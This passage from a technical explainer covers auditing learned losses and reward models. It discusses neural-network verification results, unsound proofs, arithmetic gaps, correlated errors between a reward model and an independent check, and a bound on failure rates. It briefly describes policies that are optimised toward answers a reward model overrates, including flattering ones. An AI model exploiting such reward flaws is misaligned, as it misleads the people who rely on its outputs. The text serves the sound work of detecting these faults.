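An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN, which combined CROWN's limits with branch-and-bound, won the next round, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

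| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Region covered | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | every state in a bounded box | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 6 | 275 | ring-shaped sets of states | 80 of 80 |
| VGG16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | altered versions of single images | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | each pixel changed by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

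The safety certificates are the closest match to a learned loss because each proof has to hold across the whole box, not just near one example. The tool proved half of the 12 correct and found counterexamples for the others. Bechtle and colleagues' regression loss has two inputs and fewer than 2,000 parameters, so a proof over a bounded range of targets and predictions looks feasible if the verifier supports its activation functions. The VGG16 result shows that a network's size isn't necessarily an obstacle, but a proof that covers only variations on one image would leave most of a loss's input space unchecked.

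Proofs are much harder for a language-model reward, which has billions of parameters and takes long sequences of tokens as input. A proof would also need a formula for the independent measure, and no such formula exists for "a person would approve of this answer on reflection".

Proof attempts can also run out of time, and a timeout is no evidence that the region is clean. In a separate test on 60,000 image-robustness problems, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

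A claimed proof can also be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. No counterexample contradicts these proofs, but the designers of that problem set had removed the cases where their attack found one, so a false proof would be hard to expose. Another tool also reported proofs for every transformer problem in the 2023 competition, and those claims turned out to be unsound, according to Zhou and colleagues.

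A correct proof about a formula may not hold for the code that implements it. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but training uses rounded numbers, and Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a boundary can change with the details of the arithmetic. DiscoPOP's formula stays finite at large negative inputs, but its exponential can overflow there in 32-bit arithmetic. The auditor therefore still needs to run the real code at the edges of the box.

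### When the independent measure has the same fault

Even a perfect search or proof can show only that outputs with a low learned loss also score well on the independent measure. If the loss and the measure both rate the same bad outputs as good, the audit will find nothing wrong with them.

Suppose a reward model overrates 100 bad answers out of 1,000, and the independent measure also overrates 100. If their errors are unrelated, they overlap on about ten answers, and the audit can catch the other 90. If both learned from the same flawed labels, they may overrate the same 100, and the audit catches none. The measure is 90% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the difference. The overlap matters more under optimisation, which steers the policy towards answers the reward model overrates.

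In verification research, for example, Zhou and colleagues found that two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had "proved" the absence of mistakes that the researchers had planted. In one of its modes, each tool was wrong about all ten planted mistakes on two networks. The tools agreed because they relied on the same software library, which mishandled one type of layer. Anyone who used one to check the other would have become more confident in a false result. Two other verifiers that didn't rely on the library made no false claims about those networks.

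The independent measure's reliability can go into the earlier calculation. If it recognises a bad outcome with probability s, each run reveals a fault with probability ps, so zero findings in N runs limit p to about

3/(Ns).

If an audit finds no bad outcomes in 300 runs, the upper confidence limit on their rate is 1% if the measure detects all of them, 2% if it detects half and 10% if it detects a tenth. If it detects none, there is no limit. The auditor can estimate s, the fraction detected, by mixing known failures with the outputs being judged, but the estimate will probably be too high because known failures tend to be easy to detect.

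### Choosing the independent measure

A held-out metric is usually the best choice when an outcome can be checked against facts. For example, a program can check every sum a model writes, or compare every forecast with new temperature readings. Such a metric gives the same result each time, and answers don't score higher for sounding confident or flattering. But it covers only what someone thought to measure. An auditor who tested AutoLoss-Zero's boundary loss only on another boundary metric would have missed its failure on regions.

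People can notice problems that nobody listed in advance, as OpenAI's expert testers did before the GPT-4o update. But they are slow, and they can share the reward model's faults if they supplied its labels or followed the same instructions as the labellers. An answer that only sounds right may fool a second group of people as it did the first. Judges are more independent if they have something the labellers lacked, such as reference material, more time, or the results of following the answer's advice.

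A second learned model can score millions of outputs, and the auditor can use its gradient to search for places where it disagrees with the learned loss. But a second learned model is also the measure most likely to share the loss's errors. Reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, so training the second model on different labels isn't enough to avoid shared errors if both start from the same base model.

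For these reasons, a second model is better for finding suspicious outputs than for declaring a loss safe. The auditor can run it on every output, then ask people to judge the outputs on which the two models disagree most, along with a random sample of all outputs. The outputs with the largest disagreements are more likely to contain faults. The random sample is needed for the 3/(Ns) limit, and it also gives people a chance to see outputs that both models misjudge in the same way.
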